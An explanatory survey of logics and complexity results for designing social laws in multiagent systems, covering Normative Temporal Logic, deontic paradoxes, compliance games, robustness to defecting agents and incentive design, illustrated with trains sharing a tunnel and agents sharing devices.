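Every future of the restricted system was already a future of the original, so anything that holds on all futures of the original still holds on all futures after the ban. An existential objective, which needs only one future with some property, must hold in the original if it holds in the restricted system, but a ban may delete the only future that satisfied it. In the tunnel, adding bans to β1 can never bring back the possibility of a crash, but β2 removes every future in which a train gets through.

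The abilities of a single train follow neither pattern. An agent can lose abilities when a law bans its own moves and gain them when the law bans other agents' moves. For example, the repair to β3 restricts only the westbound train, which gives the eastbound train a guaranteed way into the tunnel. A designer who tightens a law therefore has to recheck any objective about what a single agent can achieve.

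### Finding a law

Checking whether a law is effective takes polynomial time, since this is enough both to delete the forbidden moves and to check an ATL formula in the system that remains. Finding an effective law is harder because there are so many candidates. In each of the tunnel's eight states without a crash, a law can forbid a given train to move, forbid it to idle, or do neither. With two trains, there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible laws.

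Van der Hoek and colleagues showed that feasibility is NP-complete for ATL objectives and for CTL objectives, even universal ones. The problem is in NP because a law that works is short and can be checked in polynomial time.

Checking feasibility takes only polynomial time for propositional objectives, such as "no crash", which describe single states without mentioning the future. Such an objective is feasible exactly when the grand coalition has a strategy for keeping it true forever. If the model checker finds such a strategy, the designer can forbid every action that departs from it, which also solves synthesis.

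The shortcut fails for richer objectives. Suppose a single agent is in a state where p is true, and can either stay there or leave for a state where p is false. The agent can keep the objective "p is true, and the agent can eventually make it false" true forever by staying, because it always remains able to leave. But no law achieves this objective. If the law permits leaving, p may become false, and if it forbids leaving, the agent can no longer make p false. For universal objectives, a strategy for keeping the objective true yields a law, but a law may exist without such a strategy. For example, if both trains started out waiting, "on all futures, there is no crash in the next state" would be false at the outset, so no strategy could keep it true, yet β1 makes it true.

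An objective can also mention which actions are legal. A designer who must also prevent crashes can make moving always legal for the eastbound train or for the westbound train, but not for both. If both could always move, they could reach the tunnel together in two steps. To test such objectives in MOCHA, van der Hoek and colleagues added artificial agents that switch each action's legality on and off, and checked whether these agents could keep the objective true while leaving every train a legal action.

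In *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, Trevor Bench-Capon uses the same tunnel example to question this approach. Bench-Capon argues that deleting moves is a convenient way to test what happens if everyone obeys, but that it represents most real rules poorly, because agents can usually break a rule and sometimes should. For example, if the westbound train is stuck in the tunnel, the eastbound train may have to enter slowly to rescue the stranded passengers. Some researchers argue that a rule nobody can violate is not a norm at all.

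Bench-Capon also pointed out that the eastbound train must know whether the westbound train is away before it can tell whether it may enter. On a long circuit it may be unable to see this, and then the designer needs a signal as well as a law. β1 requires the train to act differently in states it may be unable to tell apart, which is the same difficulty that uniform strategies address.

### Normative Temporal Logic

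Another approach is to keep the forbidden moves in the model but mark them as forbidden. Wooldridge and van der Hoek did this in Normative ATL, whose cooperation modalities refer to a set of rules as well as a coalition. In *On the Logic of Normative Systems* (2007), Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues later applied the idea to CTL and called the result Normative Temporal Logic (NTL).

A normative system η is a set of forbidden transitions that leaves at least one legal transition in every state. NTL replaces CTL's "on all futures" and "on some future" with two operators, each followed by a tense such as "next" or "always":

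- O_η, "obligatory under η": the statement holds on all futures that never use a transition forbidden by η.
- P_η, "permitted under η": the statement holds on at least one such future.

If η forbids nothing, these are the two CTL operators again. Otherwise they lie between them, so that each of the following implies the next:

inevitable → obligatory under η → permitted under η → possible.

Whatever is inevitable is obligatory, because what holds on all futures holds on the legal ones. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, because η always leaves a legal way to continue. Whatever is permitted is possible, because every legal future is a possible future. None of these implications can be reversed in general. Suppose η forbids only the three transitions that lead to a crash in the tunnel, and both trains are away. It is then inevitable that there is no crash in the next state. It is obligatory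 but not inevitable that there is never a crash, permitted but not obligatory that both trains stay away forever, and possible but not permitted that there is a crash.

This η also differs from β1 in applying to transitions of the whole system, so it can forbid the two trains to enter together without specifying which should give way. A behavioural constraint such as β1 applies to the actions of individual trains, so it has to restrict at least one of them. The normative system is less restrictive, but it contains no instruction that either waiting train could follow on its own.

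Since every operator names its normative system, one formula can compare several. The authors gave a sound and complete axiomatisation of the logic and studied four versions of model checking, which differ in whether the model is a list of states or a compact description, and in whether the user specifies which transitions each named system forbids. If the user does not, the program has to determine whether some choice of normative systems would make the formula true, which is a form of the feasibility problem. *A temporal logic of normative systems* (2009), the extended version by Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, shows that model checking is P-complete in the easiest case, with a list of states and specified systems. In the hardest case, with a compact description and unspecified systems, it is EXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time.

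### Paradoxes and violations

Logicians have studied obligation and permission for decades in deontic logic, and have found many cases where the formal rules clash with ordinary speech. Ågotnes and colleagues discuss how NTL relates to the standard deontic logics, and some of these clashes also arise in NTL.

In Ross' paradox, one of the simplest paradoxes of deontic logic, an agent is obliged to send a letter. Sending the letter implies sending it or burning it, so the agent is also obliged to send it or burn it. In ordinary speech, that sounds like an obligation the agent could meet by burning the letter. NTL validates the inference because if the agent sends the letter on every legal future, "sent or burned" is also true on every legal future. This is harmless as a statement about legal futures, since burning the letter remains forbidden. The problem comes from reading O_η as "ought".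 The chain of implications has a similar consequence, since it makes everything inevitable obligatory.

Rules about what to do after breaking a rule cause more serious problems. In the Gentle Murder paradox, an agent must not kill, but if it does kill, it must kill gently. Killing gently is a way of killing, so an agent that is going to kill seems to have an obligation to kill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sorts the many proposed solutions to such puzzles into five groups, one of which uses time.

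NTL can handle the cases in which the second duty comes later than the violation. The forbidden transition is still in the model, and η also specifies which transitions are legal from the state it leads to. Suppose η forbids the eastbound train to enter the tunnel while both trains are waiting, and forbids any train to idle inside. When both are waiting, an NTL formula can express that there is a possible next state in which the eastbound train is in the tunnel and is obliged to leave at the following step. The train has a legal way to fulfil this duty.

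But η depends only on the present state. The eastbound train can also enter legally, if the westbound train is still away and moves up to wait as the eastbound train enters. Both routes lead to the same state, so η cannot penalise the eastbound train only when it jumped the queue. To do that, the designer has to split the state in two, one reached legally and one reached by a violation.

Gentle murder is harder still, because the violation and the manner of committing it belong to the same transition. If η forbids all killing, it forbids gentle and brutal killings alike, without ranking them. "If the agent kills, it kills gently" is then true on every legal future, but only because no legal future contains a killing, and "If the agent kills, it kills brutally" is obligatory for the same reason.

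More recent logics treat these cases directly. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) lets an obligation and a prohibition of the same act coexist once the agent has violated one of them. A killer can therefore be both forbidden to kill and obliged to kill gently without making the theory inconsistent. In this logic, "obliged to send or burn the letter" means "obliged to send it, or obliged to burn it", which is true because the agent is obliged to send it, and does not suggest that the agent may burn it. Deciding whether a set of formulas is satisfiable can take exponential memory in the full logic, though a useful part of it needs only polynomial memory. The paper focuses on a single agent, so its logic does not replace NTL's account of systems with several agents.

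### Choosing among effective laws

Often many laws can achieve the same objective, and some restrict agents far more than others. In *Conservative Social Laws* (2012), Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge proposed choosing the law that changes the system least. They argued by analogy with human societies that people accept such a law more readily, though they did not test this.

The obvious measure of change, the number of forbidden transitions, can include changes that make no difference. In their example, an administrator lends a laptop either to the director or to one of three teachers, who can pass it among themselves. If a law stops the administrator from handing it directly to the first teacher, the count goes up by one. But the designer's language can express only whether the laptop is at its base, with the director or with a teacher, so every CTL formula keeps its truth value. One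 remedy is to merge states that satisfy the same formulas before counting.

Another is to list the features that the designer does not want to lose, in order of importance. Suppose that the director may keep the laptop or return it, and the objective is that the director should never have a choice. A law can forbid keeping it or forbid returning it. A law against keeping the laptop ensures that it can always get back to its base, which the example ranks as the most important feature, while a law against returning it lets the director's turn last for ever. Each law bans one transition, so a count rates them equally, but a ranked list favours the law against keeping the laptop. A ranked list can also give harsh results, because the score depends only on the most important feature lost. A law that destroys every lesser feature therefore scores better than one that destroys only the top one.

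Finding the least disruptive law is at least as hard as finding any effective law, so it is NP-hard. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, proved that finding a law with the fewest bans is NP-hard even when agents act only once. In their example, three factories must each dump waste on one day in every three, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. This gives three disastrous outcomes, one for each day. An effective law must ban at least one factory from dumping on each day, and three bans are enough. In general, the designer must find a smallest set of actions that includes at least one action from every bad outcome. This is a well-known problem in graph theory, and the fast methods for solving it approximately can now be used to design laws.

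Shi and Naumov also considered laws that allow a bad outcome but always leave someone responsible for it. For the factories, it is enough to ban factory *a* from dumping on the first day. If all three dump on that day, *a* has broken the law. If they all dump on another day, either *b* or *c* could have prevented the disaster alone by choosing the first day. The factories keep more freedom to negotiate, but the fish die if all three still dump on the same day.

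In the 2007 framework a law lists states one by one. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, make laws more expressive by letting an ATL formula determine where an agent may perform an action. In the tunnel, the rule "a waiting eastbound train may move only if the westbound train cannot ensure that it will itself be in the tunnel at the next step" reproduces both of the bans that β1 places on the eastbound train. A designer can also combine laws, for instance by allowing only what two laws both allow. Finding a law is still NP-complete. The hard part of the proof was showing that whenever a suitable law exists, there is one of polynomial size.

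*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) found the same complexity for two related tasks, creating norms from data and revising existing ones.

All these laws only remove actions. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge had suggested in 2012 that designers might also add some, and *I Would If I Could* develops a logic with operators for both. In one example, two robots must carry an oxygen tank from a salon to a patient's room, which they can do only by moving in the same direction. One of them cannot turn right, so they have to go left twice, across a warm balcony where the tank should not be. If the designer gives that robot the missing action, they can reach the room in one step. If the designer then forbids the other robot to go left until they reach the room, they cannot cross the balcony on the way. Neither operator can replace the other, since some formulas about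 granting actions have no equivalent that uses only removal, and vice versa. Checking a given change takes polynomial time, and deciding whether a change of limited size would achieve a goal is NP-complete.

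## Whether agents will comply: incentives and robustness

An effective rule is sure to achieve its objective only if everyone obeys it. Wooldridge and van der Hoek, working with Ågotnes, studied when agents have reason to obey a rule, and how much disobedience there can be before the rule fails to achieve its objective.

### Obeying as a choice

An agent deciding whether to obey must consider what it gains from the rule and whether the others will obey too. In *Normative System Games*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) modelled this decision as a game. Each agent has a numbered list of goals, written as CTL formulas and ranked from least to most desired. The first goal is always true. An agent's utility is the number of the highest goal that the normative system guarantees. These utilities only rank outcomes for a single agent, so it makes no sense to add or compare them across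 agents.

Before the system starts, each agent chooses to comply with a proposed normative system or to defect. Agents move one at a time in this model, so every transition belongs to one agent. An agent's forbidden transitions disappear only if it complies. Each agent's payoff is its utility in the resulting system minus its utility without the normative system.

Suppose two agents share one resource, and whoever holds it can keep it for another step or hand it over. Both agents rank eight goals in the same way, each on its own behalf. Four of them matter most here:

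- Goal 4: it always remains possible for the agent to get the resource.
- Goal 6: at every point, the agent is certain to get the resource eventually.
- Goal 7: goal 6 is met, and at every point there is also a future in which the agent holds the resource at every step from the next one on.
- Goal 8: the agent holds the resource at every step on all futures.

With no rule, each agent has a utility of 4, since the other may keep the resource forever but may also hand it over. Under the rule "never keep it twice in a row", the resource alternates between the agents if both comply, and each reaches goal 6. If only agent 1 complies, agent 2 always gets the resource and can then keep it as long as it likes, so agent 2 reaches goal 7 and agent 1 stays at 4. The table gives agent 1's payoff first.

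| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

The rule is *individually rational*, meaning that every agent is better off when all comply than when there is no rule. But compliance by both agents is not a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Either agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting while the other complies. The other three outcomes are equilibria. If only agent 2 defects, it would lose by complying, and agent 1 gets 0 whether it complies or defects. If both defect, neither gains by complying alone.

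Here an agent loses nothing by complying when the other defects, so one agent may keep obeying the rule even though only the other benefits. In the strict Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player facing a defector does better to defect too, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

The payoff of 3 depends on counting "always" from the next step, as in the list above. The paper's formal definition includes the present state, so an agent that does not yet hold the resource fails goal 7. Under that definition, a lone defector gains only 2, the same as it would by complying, so mutual compliance becomes an equilibrium.

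For each of the two agents, a rule can forbid keeping the resource, forbid handing it over, or forbid neither, so there are nine possible rules. The next table uses the utilities that Ågotnes and colleagues calculated for full compliance and leaves out rules that only swap the agents' roles. The last column is based on comparing each agent's utility with what it would get by defecting alone.

| Rule | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Do both gain? | Is full compliance an equilibrium? |
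|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Agent 1 may not keep it | 4 | 7 | no | yes |
| Neither may keep it | 6 | 6 | yes | no |
| Agent 1 may not hand it over | 5 | 0 | no | yes |
| Agent 1 may not keep it, agent 2 may not hand it over | 0 | 8 | no | yes |
| Neither may hand it over | 0 | 0 | no | yes |

The only rule that benefits both agents is also the only one that an agent gains by breaking. A rule can also be an equilibrium and still be bad for both agents. The last rule leaves both with the lowest possible utility, but it is an equilibrium because neither can do better by breaking it alone.

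Checking whether full compliance with a given rule is an equilibrium takes polynomial time, since it requires only one comparison per agent. Finding such a rule is NP-complete even with two agents, and finding an individually rational rule is NP-complete even with one. In the proof for one agent, the starting state has two exits for each variable of a logical formula, one for "true" and one for "false". The agent's goal is met only if the rule closes exactly one exit of each pair and the open exits make the formula true. Finding the rule therefore means finding values that make the formula true, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

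The preservation result for universal and existential objectives also applies to agents' goals. If everyone complies, an agent with only universal goals cannot lose from a new rule, and an agent with only existential goals cannot gain from one.

The game is also very simple. Each agent makes one permanent decision, so it cannot have a policy of handing over the resource for as long as the other does the same.

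### When some agents disobey

Even a rule that everyone has reason to obey can meet with disobedience. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, mention agents that never receive the message announcing the rule, agents that see no advantage in it, and computer viruses. They therefore asked which agents a rule depends on, and defined four notions for a given rule and objective:

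- A coalition C is *sufficient* if the objective holds whenever all of C comply, whoever else complies or defects.
- C is *necessary* if the objective holds only when all of C comply.
- The rule is *k-sufficient* if every coalition of at least k agents is sufficient.
- The rule's *resilience* is the largest number of defectors it can tolerate, whoever they are.

Four agents at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. They take turns, and on each turn an agent can take one free device that it needs. The rule is that an agent holding everything it needs must release it all on its next turn. The objective is that, at every point, each agent will eventually hold everything it needs at the same time. The example works only if agents also don't give devices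 back early, because otherwise an agent could keep swapping one device for another forever.

If either a or b defects, it can keep the only printer and the other never gets it. So {a,b} is necessary, but it is not sufficient, because c and d could keep both scanners. If either c or d also complies, one scanner stays in circulation, so the coalitions {a,b,c} and {a,b,d} are both sufficient.

The resilience is 0, because either a or b can ruin the objective by defecting alone. If a leaves the conference, nobody competes with b for the printer. Any two of the three remaining agents are then sufficient, and resilience rises to 1.

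The original rule can tolerate a defection by c or by d, but its resilience does not show this. Ågotnes, van der Hoek, Tennenholtz and Wooldridge addressed such differences between agents in *Power in Normative Systems*, the best paper of the AAMAS 2009 conference according to van der Hoek's *Publications* page. They borrowed the Banzhaf index from voting theory, which counts how often one voter's support turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the conference example, a's compliance decides whether the objective holds in three of the eight combinations of compliance and defection by the other three agents. The count is also three for b, but only one each for c and d. A designer who wants to avoid single points of failure can look for a rule that spreads this power more evenly.

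To decide whether a coalition is sufficient for a universal objective, a program can remove the moves forbidden to the coalition's members and check the objective, because further compliance cannot make such an objective false. This method can fail for existential objectives. For example, "it is possible that b never gets everything it needs" is true if only b complies, because a can keep the printer, but false if a and c comply as well. In general, then, the program has to consider every larger coalition that contains the original one. The problem is co-NP-complete. A "no" answer can be proved by giving one larger coalition for which the objective fails. The problem is as hard as any in co-NP because each agent's choice to comply or defect can represent a true-or-false variable in a logical formula.

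Deciding necessity, k-sufficiency and resilience is equally hard in general. A designer who knows which agents are reliable may instead want to find a rule for which those agents are sufficient. Finding such a rule is probably harder, because it requires searching through the possible rules and testing each one against many coalitions.

### A logic of compliance

Ågotnes and colleagues also introduced Norm Compliance CTL, which extends CTL with the coalition predicates of Quantified Coalition Logic. The formula ⟨P⟩φ means that some coalition fits the description P and φ is true if exactly its members comply. [P]φ means that φ is true if exactly the members of any such coalition comply, whichever coalition it is. The claim that C is sufficient for φ can be written as [contains all of C]φ, so a model checker for the logic could test robustness directly.

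A coalition's only power in this logic is to refrain from forbidden moves. In ATL, two coalitions with no common member can always combine what each can guarantee for the next state, but in this logic they sometimes cannot. For example, if there are two ways to reach p in the next state, and a's compliance rules out one while b's rules out the other, then p remains possible if only one of them complies but becomes impossible if both do.

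The logic can also express conditions that neither a list of key agents nor a number captures. Engineers might say a plant will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. In the conference example, the exact condition is that a and b comply and at least one of c and d does. A formula can state that the objective holds for exactly the coalitions that meet such a condition.

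Compliance in this logic is irrevocable. A formula can add D to the compliant agents after three steps, but it cannot remove C at the same time.

Knobbout and Dastani (2012), in *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, extended ATL so that formulas can express what a coalition can achieve if the other agents obey the norms, or if they do not. Their agents move simultaneously. In one example, two trains face each other at opposite ends of a tunnel with room for one, and each can wait or go. One norm forbids them to enter together, and another forbids the second train to wait. With no assumption about the second train, the first cannot guarantee that both get through safely. If the second train obeys the norm against waiting, the first can guarantee it by waiting and then going. If the second train always breaks that norm, the first can guarantee it by going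 at once. The first train therefore needs to be able to predict whether the second will obey, but does not need it to obey.

They also found norms that an agent cannot avoid violating. In their model, a transition counts as a violation if the forbidden action could have produced it. A second agent can sometimes choose an action that leads to the same next state whatever the first agent does, so the first agent violates the norm even if it avoids the forbidden action. A designer can use their logic to test for such cases, and model checking still takes polynomial time.

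### Penalties

Ågotnes and colleagues accepted that punishing disobedience is a familiar and widely applicable remedy, but doubted that it would always work. Violations can be hard to detect, and penalties can be hard to impose in large systems like the internet, for instance across national borders.

Their own model leaves out monitoring, sanctions and changes to the rules while the system runs. They argue that this makes the results more general, because they do not depend on any particular form of enforcement. But it also makes some rules look more fragile than they are. A defector in the model can keep the printer for ever, whereas in practice a fine or a new rule might make it return the printer after an hour. That could still meet the objective, which requires only that everyone gets a turn eventually.

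The robustness results can also make penalties more practical. At the conference, an organiser who can ensure that a, b and one of the other two agents comply does not have to monitor the fourth.

### Predicting what self-interested agents will do

Wooldridge's later work with other colleagues returned to incentives, with agents that can adapt their behaviour to what has happened so far. Under ATL's cooperation modality, a group of agents can achieve a goal only if it has a strategy that works whatever the other agents do. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) illustrates the problem with such a cautious requirement using the example of a self-driving car. If every other driver might be conspiring to kill the passenger, the best strategy is to keep the car locked in a garage.

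Rational verification assumes instead that all agents pursue their own goals, and checks what happens in the resulting equilibria. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for this called EVE. The user supplies a model of the system, a goal for each agent and a claim about how the system behaves in equilibrium. The goals and the claim are formulas of Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), which describes a single infinite run of the system.

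Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) report in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* that the main problems in rational verification are 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL, so the time needed can grow as an exponential of an exponential. In *Normative System Games*, checking an equilibrium takes only polynomial time because each agent has just two options, while rational verification has to consider strategies that depend on the whole history. The complexity falls sharply if the formulas are restricted to GR(1), a part of LTL that still covers many practical requirements about how a system responds to events. In several such cases, polynomial memory or even polynomial time is enough.

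If the equilibria are bad, a designer can try to change them. Wooldridge and colleagues first studied this in 2013, using taxes on actions in games that agents play only once. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) extended the idea to games that go on forever. The agents in these games care first about achieving their goals and only then about keeping costs down, so a tax can influence how an agent pursues its goal but cannot make it give the goal up.

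*Incentive Design for Rational Agents* (Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024) removes this limit by letting goals take numerical values. In its example, two firms discharge waste water into a river used by a village downstream. At each step, a firm earns 0.4 if it discharges untreated water and 0.2 if it cleans the water first. The river gets dirtier if both firms discharge untreated water, stays the same if one does, and recovers if neither does. Without a tax, it is an equilibrium for both firms to discharge untreated water at every step, which eventually ruins the river permanently.

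In one example, two firms discharge into a river that a regulator wants to keep clean. A static tax, which cannot depend on past events, can target discharges by one firm, which seems unfair, or by both, which costs them more than necessary because one clean firm is enough. A dynamic tax can alternate between the firms so that they take turns cleaning, and they earn more in total than if both were taxed. However, the example's formal goals rate each firm by its worst moment, and by that measure alternating the tax is no better for either firm than taxing both.

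Verifying that a given incentive scheme works is 2EXPTIME-complete for both static and dynamic schemes. Finding a static scheme is also 2EXPTIME-complete, but the known method for finding a dynamic one may take exponentially longer. Hyland and colleagues therefore suggest using static incentives where they are enough, since they are also easier to explain and put into practice.

These schemes assume that the designer can see what it taxes. Hyland's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which Wooldridge co-supervised, also covers cases where the designer sees only some of the variables. A contract must then lead the agents to achieve the designer's goal and let the designer verify from those variables that they have done so. The design problem therefore includes the difficulty of detection, which was one of the original reasons for doubting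 penalties.

The thesis also studies agents that pay one another, with no central designer, and agents that are not perfectly rational. In one of its models, an agent weighs what it would gain from a new course of action against the mental effort of departing from its habits, so an incentive large enough for a perfectly rational agent may be too small for this agent. Hyland concludes that computing incentives automatically would take too much computation for any reasonably large system, and that the method is mainly useful for now in small, well-defined domains.
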